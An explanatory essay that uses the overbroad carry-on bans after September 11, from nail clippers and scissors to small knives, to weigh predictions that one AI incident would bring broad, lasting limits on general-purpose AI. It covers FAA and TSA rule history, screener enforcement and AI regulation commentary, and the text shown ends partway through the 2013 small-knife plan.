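# Airport bans on everyday items after September 11 as a precedent for limits on general-purpose AI after an incident

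## The comparison, and what passengers could carry before September 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon; the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers tried to retake it. In the weeks that followed, screeners at American airports confiscated knives, scissors, tools and nail clippers. People now cite those confiscations as a precedent when they predict that one serious AI incident would bring broad and lasting limits on what AI systems may do for anybody, including the great majority of users who mean no harm.

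Three organisations matter for the airport rules. In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation, was responsible for both regulating aviation security and promoting the airline industry, a mandate that the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, called "sometimes conflicting". The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created two months after the attacks, took over the checkpoints and publishes the prohibited items list, which covers what passengers may not carry into the cabin. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for international flights. Coordination between the TSA and ICAO takes years, according to a pilot and jet-booking executive interviewed for Skeptic's *Why Airport Rules (Almost) Never Change*.

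### Four claims in one prediction

The prediction bundles four claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

1. Rules spread from the item used in an incident to items that resemble it. The test is to set the hijackers' weapons beside the things that the government banned afterwards.
2. Enforcement goes further than the rule. Checkpoint officers have screener discretion, the power to refuse an item even if the list permits it, so the list alone does not show what passengers lost.
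3. The rule outlives its reason. MIT Technology Review's *Airport Insecurity* gives an example: after September 11 passengers and crew would no longer let anyone hijack a plane, so taking nail files guarded against an attack that could not succeed again.
4. General-purpose AI would get the same treatment. This one is a forecast, and airport history can only make it more or less likely.

Breadth means how far a rule reaches beyond the thing used in the incident. After hijackings with knives, a ban on nail files is broader than a ban on knives. In Smithsonian magazine's *Knives on Planes*, a pilot recalled a screener who insisted on breaking the file off a pair of nail clippers, although the cockpit held a crash axe. Persistence means how long a rule stays in force, especially after the original reason for it has weakened. When authorities foiled a plot to use liquid explosives on airliners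 in 2006, the TSA banned all liquids from carry-on bags. That total ban lasted about six weeks, according to Fortune (2025), but the looser limits that replaced it have lasted far longer.

A dual-use item is an object or program that was not made as a weapon but can be used as one, such as a pocket knife. A general-purpose capability is an ability of an AI system that has many harmless uses and some harmful ones. Coding is an example, since payroll software and malware take much the same skill to write.

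### The forecasting dispute about an AI disaster

The best-known version of the comparison is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It responds to a pessimistic view that the author attributes to the writer David Chapman, among others. On that view, governments did little about the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed several million people, so a public AI disaster would change little either.

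The author's counterexample is Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. It "didn't even conclusively kill any particular person", yet the author says activists then won regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense. COVID-19 differs because a virus is a natural phenomenon, whereas the public, the press and politicians can blame the owners of a reactor or an AI laboratory. If the media could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company, the author expects a near shutdown of AI research and a long-term response much closer to the one after September 11 than to the one after COVID-19. The author predicts "There'd be a TSA and a war in the wrong country", along with a new homeland security department and bigger budgets for the intelligence agencies.

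Readers questioned both halves of this comparison. On the nuclear half, one commenter noted that the main pressure had been against military uses of nuclear power, which largely escaped regulation. The AI equivalent would be barring the public from buying graphics chips while the laboratories carry on. Another commenter listed further differences between the reactor accident and the pandemic. A country can prevent its own meltdowns without help from abroad. The losses from rules that slow growth are less visible than public spending. The anti-nuclear lobby was probably larger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness, and meltdowns looked more preventable. The author conceded that this was a better explanation than the post's own.

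One commenter replied to the forecast more bluntly that "we don't know what would happen". They thought a "warning shot", meaning an event in which people believe AI caused a very large amount of destruction, could plausibly either delay or hasten advanced AI. Another reader agreed that a large disaster would produce strong rules but worried that a small one, which seems more likely, would not. It is also hard to establish whether an AI was responsible. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI and others blaming hackers, terrorists or an accident. The case against the AI is fairly convincing a year later, but by then the disaster is no longer news. Others doubted that a ban could work because, unlike uranium, graphics chips are easy to order and source code is easy to copy.

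I find the blame argument the strongest part of the post, but it supports less than the prediction needs.

It predicts how severely the response would affect laboratories and their research, but not that ordinary users would lose harmless capabilities because those capabilities resemble a harmful one, as passengers lost nail clippers. It also assumes deaths in the millions.

A statement from the AI developer Anthropic comes closer. In October 2024 it urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and still fails to prevent the risks. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* also argues against regulating AI use by use. Companies offer chatbots to consumers as "fully general products", which can write code, summarise documents or, in principle, help cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic wanted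 rules to apply to the underlying model. But a rule about a model affects everything people do with it, and the rule stays narrow only if, as Anthropic proposed, tests quickly clear the models that pose no catastrophic risk. Anthropic sells general-purpose models and has an interest in narrow rules, though this does not make its warning wrong.

The eighteen months ran out in April 2026, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Commentators have since criticized governments both for improvising and for failing to act. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argued that future AI risks will be harder to handle ad hoc. After an Anthropic model was withdrawn in June, the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer objected to "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls, in remarks reprinted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic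 model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) said that by late September governments had responded to a flood of incidents mostly by "debating, drafting and waiting". In December, *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2026) made the same complaint about the United States. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) had pointed out in April that nobody had proposed a law for the moment when a crisis hits. Both criticisms can be true, because a government without such a law may wait for months and then use whatever existing power is easiest to invoke.

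### The carry-on rules before the attacks

Before 2001 the FAA wrote the security rules and the airlines carried them out, mostly through contract security companies. The FAA first ordered airlines to screen passengers in 1972, during a worldwide wave of hijackings. Checkpoint screening was itself an incident-driven rule, meaning a restriction adopted because of one event or a short run of similar events. The 9/11 Commission found that decisive action had historically come "only after a disaster had occurred or a specific plot had been discovered".

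From the start, the FAA let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches, and by September 2001 the exception had stood for 29 years. *FAA's exception for knives puzzling to some*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Gerald Dillingham, who led aviation work at Congress's investigative agency, was still looking for an explanation of the four-inch limit three days after the attacks. It seems that a lenient rule, like a strict one, can stay in force after people have forgotten the reasons for it.

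The Commission found three reasons why the FAA tolerated small knives in general: the agency did not consider them menacing, most local laws let people carry them, and finding them would have required much more sensitive metal detectors. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives failed because many more innocent alarms would have worsened congestion at the checkpoints. Flynn (2004), a former FAA security chief, wrote in *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn* that "innocent reasons for carrying them far exceeded any menace they seemed to convey". This judgment about a dual-use item was defensible given what officials knew in 1993.

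The FAA told airlines to use common sense about items other than guns, explosives, large knives and a few chemicals. The airlines' trade associations then set out what that meant in a manual, the Checkpoint Operations Guide, which the FAA approved. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* describes the resulting rules on knives and sprays. The evidence on scissors and sporting goods comes from the manual's 1994 edition, which the Associated Press obtained and CBS News' *Boxcutters Weren't Allowed Pre-9/11* summarised.

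| Item | FAA guidelines | Airlines' guide |
|---|---|---|
| Knife, blade of 4 inches or more | Barred | Barred |
| Pocket knife, blade under 4 inches | Not barred, unless illegal locally | Permitted, unless "menacing" or illegal locally |
| Box cutter | Left to the airlines | Barred from the cabin |
| Mace, tear gas | Barred | Barred without the airline's permission |
| Scissors, knitting needles, darts, baseball bats | Left to the airlines | Permitted (1994 edition) |

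The second and third rows were hard to apply because box cutters and pocket utility knives are both short blades in handles, and the guide gave screeners no way to tell them apart. Commission staff thought the arrangement let both the FAA and the airlines deny responsibility for hard and probably unpopular decisions.

Screeners applied the rule more strictly than written in some ways and more loosely in others. Motley Rice's *If you give a terrorist an inch, he will take a mile* reports that screeners later testified that when they measured blades at all, they used their identification badges. The badges were only about 3.5 inches long, which made the rule slightly stricter. The screeners also testified that they took "menacing" to mean serrated, which made the rule looser. A manager who had overseen screening for one airline told Commission staff "It didn't work that way" when asked whether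 screeners really exercised discretion over items that no rule expressly barred.

Official accounts disagree about whether passengers could carry box cutters before the attacks. The TSA's *Aviation Security*, a then-and-now fact sheet, lists them as allowed, but the airlines' guide lists them as banned. An FAA spokeswoman explained that the ban was an industry requirement, not a government order, while a former FAA chief counsel insisted that only the FAA could prohibit items. The question had some legal importance because victims' families sued the airlines. It may have made little difference in practice, because screeners were not looking for small blades. The Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) shows that the FAA never tested checkpoints on short knives, and that the metal detectors responded to objects with at least as much metal as a .22-caliber gun. The main checkpoint for one of the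 hijacked flights reported no confiscated knives in all of 2000.

### What the hijackers carried

Staff of the 9/11 Commission concluded from purchase records and other evidence that the hijackers' primary weapons were knives with blades under four inches. Mohamed Atta, who piloted the first plane, had bought two Swiss Army knives at Zurich airport in July and a multi-tool in Florida twelve days before the attacks. According to the Commission's *The Four Flights*, passengers and crew who phoned from the planes reported knives on all four flights. Only one report, from American Airlines Flight 77, specified box cutters, although these are the weapons people commonly remember. John Ashcroft, the attorney general at the time, also said that some of the hijackers used them. Callers from at least two flights described mace or pepper spray, and callers from three described a bomb threat.

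An early FAA summary also mentioned a shooting on Flight 11. Commission staff judged it a garbled account of a stabbing. Neither of the two flight attendants who phoned from that plane mentioned a gun, the supposed victim sat where witnesses placed the stabbed passenger, and investigators found no sign that the hijackers had bought firearms.

Nobody knows which blades went onto which plane. Of the three airports where the hijacked flights began, only Washington Dulles filmed its checkpoints. Its footage shows three of the five Flight 77 hijackers setting off a metal detector. Two of them also set off a second one, and screeners checked those two with a hand-held detector and let them through. An expert who reviewed the tape for the Commission called the screening "marginal at best". Better screening might have made no difference to the knives, since a screener who found a short pocket knife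 would most likely have handed it back under the rules at the time. The Commission staff's "best working hypothesis" was that a number of the hijackers carried short knives that the rules permitted. The rules already barred Mace and pepper spray, so a longer list of banned items would not have helped with those.

The breadth of a ban can be measured by how far it extends beyond short-bladed knives, which were used in the attacks. A ban that includes scissors is broader, and one that includes nail clippers is broader still. In the first days, officials knew less about the weapons than the Commission later did, so they worded the ban broadly. By September 14 the FAA had prohibited any "cutting instrument" in the cabin, which covers anything with an edge.

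## How a ban on knives reached nail clippers

The FAA announced its emergency ban on September 12, 2001, while airliners were still grounded. Zielbauer and Sullivan (2001) reported the next morning, in *F.A.A. Announces Stricter Rules; Knives No Longer Allowed*, that it covered knives and cutting instruments "of any size" and any material. Before flights could resume, airlines and airports had to certify that the new measures were in place. They finished on September 14, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Mead (2001), in *Status of Airline Security After September 11, 2001*.

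On September 25, the FAA's acting deputy administrator told a Senate committee that the banned cutting instruments included knives, box cutters, scissors and straight-edged razors, and that shops beyond the checkpoints could no longer sell them (Belger, 2001, *Aviation Security Measures, Including The Screening Of Passengers And Property*). Neither account of the order mentions nail clippers, but clippers cut, and the ban covered cutting instruments "of any size", so screeners had no minimum size below which they could allow an item. Later summaries make the order sound narrower than it was. Fortune (2026), for example, describes it as a ban on knives and box cutters.

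### From cutting instruments to manicure sets

Local officials widened the order further when they explained it to the public. In Honolulu, a spokeswoman for Hawaii's transportation department said the airport would allow no "sharp objects", nor anything that looked like a gun or an explosive. According to *Collection of banned items grows at airport* (Asato, 2001), Honolulu screeners took more than 1,500 items in the week or so after the attacks, 70 percent above normal. These included 837 scissors, 140 knives (butter knives among them), cuticle removers, a hammer and a spent machine-gun shell that its owner used as a paperweight.

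The spokeswoman justified taking even toy guns by saying that passengers and crew needed "a level of comfort and safety". That aim is different from stopping a hijacking, and it justifies taking things that only look alarming. The airport's security coordinator thought probably nine in ten of the owners were "totally innocent". Holding up a confiscated can opener, the coordinator predicted that such things would never fly again.

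Los Angeles went further, banning manicure sets, disposable razors, most kitchen utensils, and even aerosol deodorant, which is not a cutting instrument. By September 18, screeners there were taking more than 5,000 items a day, according to Los Angeles World Airports' *Security Officials at LAX Confiscate 5,000 Banned Items Daily* (2001). Police destroyed the confiscated items.

At Rapid City, South Dakota, security staff also took fingernail clippers and scissors from a Northwest Airlines pilot. He became so angry that police intervened, but he then flew the plane to Minneapolis on schedule, according to the Irish Examiner's *Pilot enraged over confiscated nail clippers*. Some airlines may have had stricter rules. A traveller wrote on a Fodor's (2001) forum that Delta had said by phone on September 28 that clippers and tweezers were not allowed. One forum post is weak evidence, but airlines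 were free to set such rules. The following April, the TSA (2002) was still warning passengers in a press release that individual airlines might restrict any item.

### The October list and the attached file

On October 8, less than four weeks after the attacks, the FAA published a list of what passengers could and could not carry. It permitted nail clippers by name, along with tweezers, safety razors and eyelash curlers. The date comes from the Associated Press report *FAA imposes new restrictions on luggage* (2001), and most of the items come from a fuller AP report, Salant's *FAA limits passengers to one carry-on bag*.

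The same list also barred baseball bats, golf clubs, pool cues, ski poles and hockey sticks, which don't cut and which the hijackers had not used. It barred corkscrews and metal nail files too. *Items Permitted & Prohibited in Carry-Ons*, a copy of the rules from Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, lists metal nail files under "cutting instruments", next to ice picks and straight razors.

The FAA allowed nail clippers but banned the small metal file that swings out from the handle of many of them. A screener could let the clippers through intact, take them, or snap off the file, as the screener in Smithsonian magazine's anecdote did. The Washington Times reported a similar case in November. A man carried a money clip with a nail file and a two-inch knife attached through Reagan National Airport on October 24. On his way home four days later, a guard at Fort Lauderdale told him he could surrender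 the clip or have the knife and file removed.

After the TSA took over the rules, its list of April 30, 2002 explicitly permitted "Nail clippers with nail files attached". The specific wording suggests that the attached files had been causing trouble. *TSA Releases New Expanded List of Prohibited Items* (FWAAA, 2002), a forum post from that day, reproduces the full lists; the archived official release has the same surrounding text but is missing the lists. Years later, an anonymous commenter on the TSA's blog, who claimed to have worked as a screener before and after the agency took over, gave the same explanation: "It was the file that was a problem".

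| Item | FAA order, September 2001 | FAA list, October 8, 2001 | TSA list, April 30, 2002 | TSA rule, February 14, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket knife | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Metal scissors | Banned | Banned | Banned if pointed | Banned if pointed |
| Metal nail file | Not named | Banned | Permitted | Permitted |
| Nail clippers | Not named | Permitted | Permitted, even with a file | Permitted |
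| Corkscrew | Not named | Banned | Banned | Permitted |
| Baseball bat | Not named | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The first column reflects how officials and reporters described the order. The directive itself may have gone into more detail.

Some screeners kept confiscating nail clippers after the FAA allowed them at every airport. In early November, four weeks after the change, a senior FAA official told The Washington Times that practice was "inconsistent", with clippers getting through at some airports and not at others. The same week, Firestone wrote in the New York Times article *The Leader in Airport Security, and in Lapses* that screeners were confiscating clippers "by the hundreds".

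### Was there ever a ban on clippers?

The FAA may have banned nail clippers between September 12 and October 8, 2001. Its order was worded broadly enough to cover them, and some screeners applied it that way, but no public description of the order mentions clippers. From October 8, the FAA expressly allowed clippers and banned only the file.

The TSA itself restricted nail clippers only briefly, if at all. It formally took over most of the FAA's security regulations on February 22, 2002, and by April 30 it was permitting both clippers and files. During the roughly nine weeks in between, the FAA's ban on metal files may still have applied under the TSA, which would have affected clippers with a file attached. According to the former screener's comment, the file ban ended in "early 2002", which could mean before or after the TSA took over.

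In December 2010, the TSA's official blogger, who signed as Blogger Bob, wrote that nail clippers "have never been prohibited by TSA". This was true of the TSA's written policy, but it left out the first weeks under the FAA and what happened at checkpoints. Readers replied with accounts of clippers they had lost, some as late as 2005 or 2006. Nobody has verified those accounts, but Blogger Bob did not dismiss them. He answered that "Mistakes are made" and that clippers with an actual knife blade were still banned. He wrote the post in response to a story about officers taking clippers from soldiers who were carrying rifles. Snopes judged that story probably false in *Yankee Clippers* because it rested on one anonymous teller and resembled a tale from 2004.

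TSA also misstated when it had allowed nail clippers. In *Lighters, Nail Clippers and Lithium Batteries* (2008), a TSA blogger wrote that clippers, "as well as smaller scissors and tools", had been allowed since December 2005. TSA's rule change that month, *Prohibited Items; Allowing Small Scissors and Small Tools* (2005), concerned scissors and tools. Clippers had already been permitted for years, and the blogger seems to have grouped them with the other items by mistake.

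Outside accounts give yet another date. According to AviationPros' *Review of Banned Items on Commercial Airplanes* (2005), the TSA relaxed its rules on clippers and files at the end of 2002. The travel writer Leff, in *TSA*, described a revised list as "lifting the ban on nail clippers". The revision did allow corkscrews again, and reporters probably assumed that everything on the new permitted list was newly permitted, a natural mistake if they had seen screeners taking clippers all year.

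The number of clippers seized is unknown. AviationPros calls clippers and files the most commonly seized items after the attacks but gives no figures, while in the Honolulu count scissors made up more than half. Screeners seem to have kept seizing at least the files long after the TSA allowed them. In November 2004 Peter DeFazio, the senior Democrat on the House aviation subcommittee, described the seized items as "Primarily nail files and small knives and scissors", in Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Post 9/11 seizures confound airport security*.

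The nail clipper is the standard example of a rule that reached too far, but a written ban on clippers, if there was one, lasted less than a month. Most of the overreach after that was in enforcement. Anyone who looks only at the text of a restriction on AI, or only at how quickly a government corrects that text, could also miss overreach in how it is enforced.

### The rule of February 2003

For the first year, the TSA published its lists of banned items on its website and in press releases. On February 14, 2003, it published them with a legal explanation as an interpretive rule, which is an agency's official reading of a regulation already in force. The regulation barred passengers from carrying "a weapon, explosive, or incendiary" past the checkpoint, and TSA's *Prohibited Items* (2003) set out what those words covered.

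Congress had asked for part of this when it told the TSA to assess periodically whether there were dual-use items, inform screeners of them and include current lists in their training. The U.S. Code's *Administration and Personnel* (2011) defines such an item as one that "may seem harmless but that may be used as a weapon". The definition sets no threshold for how likely or how harmful the misuse must be, so a belt or a glass bottle would qualify. The provision covers screener training and does not order a ban on the items. The TSA added the ban itself, writing that the dual-use items among its examples "also are prohibited".

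The agency's own test was somewhat tighter. An item counted as a weapon if it was made as one, or if it resembled a purpose-made weapon so closely that it looked like one or was "easily used as" one. The TSA banned realistic replica guns for their looks alone, because they could intimidate a crew. Its standard for clubs was looser, and it banned sports equipment that was merely "capable of being used" as a weapon.

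Lists of prohibited and permitted items followed the test. The prohibited list had six categories: guns, sharp objects, club-like items, explosives, incendiaries, and disabling chemicals grouped with other dangerous items. It included knives of any length, except plastic cutlery and round-bladed butter knives, as well as pointed metal scissors, screwdrivers, cricket bats, wrenches and pliers. The permitted list included nail clippers, nail files, tweezers, corkscrews, cigar cutters and knitting needles, and neither list mentioned can openers.

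These results are hard to derive from the test. A steel knitting needle is at least as easy to stab with as a short screwdriver, but the TSA allowed the needle and banned the screwdriver unless it was part of an eyeglass repair kit. A passenger with an artificial leg could bring the drill used to fit it. The TSA gave medical necessity and an appearance of "little risk" as its grounds for permitting items, and it acknowledged that some permitted items might seem to fall within the banned categories. The categories were wide enough to include nail clippers, which were allowed only because they were on the list of permitted items.

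The fourth part of the TSA's rule let screeners refuse even an item on the permitted list if they judged it to be a weapon, explosive or incendiary. The rule's example was a cigar cutter that "appears unusually dangerous". Screeners could admit things that appeared on neither list, but the rule gave them no comparable power to admit something on the prohibited list. They therefore had to take a pocket knife even if they thought it harmless, and could take an odd-looking pair of nail clippers if it worried them. The TSA also kept the power to ban a permitted item without first publishing a change.

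TSA's *Permitted and Prohibited Items* (2002), a chart from November of that year, already warned that a screener might find an item on the permitted list dangerous and turn it away. So the agency could truthfully tell the public that clippers were allowed while an officer, acting within the rules, refused a particular pair. Some of what Blogger Bob called mistakes may have been officers using this discretion.

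### Why officers took permitted items

The obvious explanation is that officers feared blame. They could lose their job for letting a weapon through, while taking a pair of clippers only annoyed one passenger. This imbalance became much worse in the autumn of 2001. On October 30 the transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, announced that the FAA would respond to any breach of a secure area by halting flights, emptying the concourse and screening everyone again, according to Government Executive's *Transportation Secretary cracks down on airport security violations* (2001). Mead told senators that there had been about 90 such evacuations and rescreenings by mid-November.

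Four days after Mineta's announcement, screeners at Chicago's O'Hare airport took scissors from a passenger's bag but missed seven knives, a stun gun and a can labelled pepper spray in the same bag. Gate staff found them. The Washington Times reported that the screening contractor, Argenbright Security, fired seven employees over it. Argenbright soon promised to immediately dismiss anyone who did not follow strict procedures.

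Congress later wrote a version of this pressure into law. A screener who failed an operational test could not perform that task again until retrained, but there was no equivalent penalty for seizing a harmless item. The annual review did take some account of how screeners treated passengers, since it assessed whether they worked "courteously, vigilantly, and effectively".

Blame cannot fully explain why screeners took clippers, though. They were already doing so in September, weeks before Mineta's policy, when the FAA's loose wording and the wish to reassure passengers were reason enough. In the same weeks, other checkpoints let prohibited items through. Passengers told The Washington Times that they had carried knives and corkscrews past screeners at Dulles and Reagan before officers elsewhere found them. Federal inspectors found that seven of 20 screeners at Dulles could not pass a basic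 skills test. Mead's staff watched checkpoints at 58 airports and concluded that screeners often did not know or understand the new requirements.

Confusion about the rules explains why officers both confiscated permitted items and let banned ones through, and it probably explains much of the variation between airports. Fear of blame better explains why officers kept confiscating permitted items for years after the lists were clear. The two also reinforce each other, since an officer who is unsure of the rule and afraid of missing a banned item has good reason to take the clippers.

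Searching for minor items also seems to have distracted officers from more dangerous ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *FAA still seeing lapses at O'Hare airport*, a federal agent described a screener who confiscated a man's clippers but missed a saw with three spare blades in the bag. In an essay that circulated as Infowarrior's *Former TSA chief op-ed is surprisingly honest*, Kip Hawley, who ran the TSA from 2005, recalled a test in which the agency put dummy bomb parts near cigarette lighters in carry-on bags. Officers found the lighters and missed the bomb parts. He said that constantly praising officers for finding listed items had turned screening into "an Easter-egg hunt".

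That test, like the inspections of 2001, was designed to catch officers missing something dangerous. In 2008 a reader of the TSA's blog proposed testing for the opposite mistake by sending ordinary scissors, files and batteries through the checkpoints and recording how often officers took items the rules allowed.

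## How scissors came off the list and small knives did not

Between 2005 and 2013 the government tried to loosen the prohibited items list to allow lighters, small scissors and tools, and small pocket knives in the cabin. It succeeded with all but the knives, which have been banned for 25 years.

| Item | Banned from | Date set for allowing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighters | March 1, 2005, under a statute | August 4, 2007 | Allowed, after a second statute |
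| Pointed scissors, blades up to 4 inches | September 2001 | December 22, 2005 | Allowed |
| Pocket knives, blades up to 2.36 inches | September 2001 | April 25, 2013 | TSA dropped the plan on June 5, 2013 |

### Congress bans lighters, then relents

In early 2003 the TSA let each passenger carry two lighters. An intelligence law of December 2004 ordered the agency to prohibit butane lighters, and on March 1, 2005 the TSA banned all lighters. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, the TSA explained that most of the lighters it had permitted burned butane and that officers often could not tell them from lighters with another fuel. The TSA's rule went further than the law because a ban on all lighters was easier to enforce, and it was also easy to teach to officers.

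TSA's *Prohibited Items; Allowing Scissors for Ostomates* (2005) reprints the full list as of that August, which left an obvious gap by prohibiting all lighters but permitting up to four books of matches.

A spending law for 2007 allowed the TSA to lift the lighter ban, and the agency stopped enforcing it on August 4 of that year, after 29 months. The TSA said that lighters posed no significant threat and that officers should be looking for explosives and firearms. It had made much the same argument about scissors in December 2005 and had changed that rule within three weeks. With lighters, it had to wait for Congress because a statute had ordered the ban.

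### From ostomy scissors to all small scissors

People with ostomies were the first passengers allowed to carry pointed scissors again. An ostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a pouch. The wearer changes the pouch every 3 to 24 hours and usually has to cut a stiff plate to fit the opening, which is hard to do with blunt scissors. About 750,000 Americans had ostomies, and some had told the TSA that they avoided flying partly because of the ban. From August 29, 2005, the agency let them carry pointed scissors up to four inches long, including the handles. They also had to carry their pouches or other ostomy supplies, which showed officers what the scissors were for.

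The TSA gave two reasons why allowing ostomy scissors was safe. Few passengers would carry them, and planes now had hardened cockpit doors, air marshals and some armed pilots. The second reason applied equally well to other scissors, and within four months the agency had extended it to them.

On December 2, Kip Hawley announced that from December 22 passengers could carry pointed scissors with blades up to four inches, measured from the pivot, and screwdrivers, wrenches, pliers and similar tools up to seven inches. Knives of any length stayed banned, along with hammers, drills, saws and crowbars.

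Hawley defended the change ten days later at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *The Transportation Security Administration's New Commercial Aviation Passenger Screening Procedures* (2006). He described parts of the post-9/11 regime as "security scaffolding" that the government had built in a hurry and could now remove. Between April and September 2005, officers had found almost 9.4 million prohibited items in carry-on bags. The TSA counted 1,762,571 sharp objects other than knives and box cutters, most of them scissors, and 468,033 tools, which together made up nearly a quarter of the total. Officers had to open a bag for each pair of scissors. Hawley argued that this work made passengers less safe, because a long list of banned items became "a clutter in the mind of the screener", who should be looking for a detonator.

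The TSA based its size limits partly on what officers could judge on an X-ray screen. A TSA working group had first proposed allowing only scissors under 2.36 inches. Even that was more lenient than the guidance from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, which recommended banning pointed scissors of any size from the cabin. The TSA settled on four inches because, Hawley said, virtually all the scissors officers found were about that long or shorter, so officers would seldom face a close call. For tools, he said seven inches was too short for anyone using one as a club to get a good "bat speed."

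### The flight attendants' case

Patricia Friend, who led the Association of Flight Attendants, accepted at the same hearing that bombs deserved more attention, but she objected to making the cabin less safe in exchange. A hardened cockpit door protects the pilots but not the flight attendants, who work outside it. Twenty-five flight attendants died on September 11, and the hijackers killed some of them before anyone else. Four years later, few cabin crew had any serious self-defence training. The TSA's course was voluntary, took several days and fell on their days off. Senator Ted Stevens, who chaired the hearing, said 727 of about 220,000 pilots and flight attendants had taken it.

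Friend also distrusted the reasoning behind the change. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA in 2001, had testified that on September 10 her agency saw explosives as the most dangerous threat to aircraft. The next day, the hijackers used knives. Friend thought that relaxing the rules on blades to concentrate on bombs meant returning to the FAA's view before the attacks.

Hawley replied that an attacker could also use a pen, a belt, a credit card or bare hands, and nobody proposed to ban those. Opponents who later spoke to GAO reasonably countered that scissors need no preparation, whereas a passenger who breaks a bottle to make a blade alerts everyone nearby. Two of the people GAO interviewed also raised the risk when pilots open the cockpit door in flight. Crews then typically block the aisle with a drinks cart and a flight attendant behind it, but an attacker with scissors could get past by attacking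 the flight attendant.

Friend's written testimony included a letter that a flight attendant, Ginny Cavins, had sent to Garvey in April 2001, five months before the attacks. The year before, a passenger on Cavins's Alaska Airlines flight had drawn a knife with a two-and-a-half-inch blade, broken into the cockpit and lunged for the controls. Cavins asked for stronger cockpit doors and restrictions on knives. Her letter is strong evidence for both measures but weaker evidence against the 2005 change, because airlines had since fitted the doors and the TSA was not proposing to allow knives.

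Hawley and Friend were largely arguing about different dangers. Hawley meant the loss of an aircraft, while Friend meant a stabbing in the cabin, which the TSA conceded was possible with scissors. Friend's alternative, which had no downside for crews, was for airports to strictly enforce the existing limits on carry-on bags. Officers would then have less to search and more time to look for explosives.

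Others joined the flight attendants. Carie Lemack, whose mother died on the first hijacked plane and who co-founded the group Families of September 11, wrote to the committee that aviation security was "not a zero-sum game". Representative Edward Markey said the TSA was trying to save money when it should be asking for more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Few Carry-On Items Come Off the No-Fly List*. A House bill, H.R. 4452, would have let the TSA add items to the list but never remove them, and Friend said Senator Hillary Clinton planned to introduce a Senate version that week. Stevens, who told Hawley he was "not happy with this", offered to co-sponsor the Senate version if it also limited passengers to one bag. The scissors rule still took effect on schedule.

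### What GAO found after fourteen months

In April 2007 GAO reported on whether the change had worked. It interviewed 13 aviation stakeholders, including airline associations, the largest pilots' and flight attendants' unions and five security experts. Nine supported the change and four opposed it. The supporters said that other defences made small scissors and tools a minor threat and that officers could now concentrate on bombs.

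GAO found that officers had spent less than 1 percent of their time, about a minute a day each, searching for the 1.8 million sharp objects. This is compatible with Hawley's Senate testimony, which described the large total across all officers. Officers found roughly 10,000 of the objects a day. At the two or three minutes a bag that Hawley gave, the searches took 20,000 to 30,000 minutes a day, or about half a minute for each of the 48,000 or so officers the TSA employed in early 2007.

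The change also did not visibly free up staff. GAO asked the security directors of 19 airports that had tested new screening procedures whether this change and a second one, which cut the number of passengers picked for extra screening, had freed officers for other work. Thirteen said no. The TSA's follow-up studies, at six to nine airports, found that the share of bags searched rose by 0.1 percentage points after 30 days, then fell by 2.3 points after 60 days and by 0.7 after 90. GAO considered these studies too loosely designed to show that the new rule caused the drop.

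Hawley's argument about clutter could hold even if officers saved almost no search time, because they might miss fewer bombs simply by having fewer things to look for. The TSA could check this because its X-ray machines project false images of weapons and bombs into real bags and record whether the officer notices. But the agency had made other changes in the same months, including a ban on liquids, and GAO could not separate the effects. Average training in recognising bombs rose from 0.42 hours a month per officer in October 2004 to 2.10 in February 2007, but that increase had begun before the scissors rule. GAO concluded that the rule's effect on explosives detection was unclear.

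The safety results were better. GAO's analysts read the TSA's incident reports from December 22, 2005 to the end of February 2007 and found no reported in-flight case involving small scissors or tools. Both the TSA and its critics acknowledged that fourteen months without a reported case could not rule out a rare attack, but the reports are evidence against the fear that ordinary unruly passengers would soon be attacking crews with scissors.

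The TSA told GAO that it would have made the change even if it saved no time, because small scissors no longer posed a significant risk. That was probably a better argument than efficiency, since it depended on judging the threat correctly rather than on savings that the agency never demonstrated.

### The plan to allow small knives

The TSA began reviewing the whole list again in 2011, after senators questioned its new administrator, John Pistole, about risk at his confirmation hearing. A working group rated the risk of each item as high, medium, low or none for each way a terrorist might try to use it. According to GAO's study of the episode, published in February 2015, the group rated small knives a high risk for certain attacks on passengers and crew and for crimes by individual passengers. The other ratings remain secret. The TSA nevertheless concluded that allowing small knives would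 not raise the overall risk of losing an aircraft.

The practical case for allowing small knives resembled the one for scissors. Using figures from before 2009, the TSA estimated that knives with blades under 2.36 inches made up about half of the items passengers gave up at checkpoints, excluding firearms and incendiaries. That length is six centimetres, above which ICAO's guidance suggests prohibiting knives.

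On March 5, 2013, the TSA announced that from April 25 passengers could carry knives with blades no longer than 2.36 inches and less than half an inch wide. The blade could not lock, and the handle could not have a moulded or non-slip grip. The air marshals had asked for some of these restrictions in February. The change would also have allowed toy bats, billiard cues, ski poles, hockey and lacrosse sticks, and two golf clubs per passenger.

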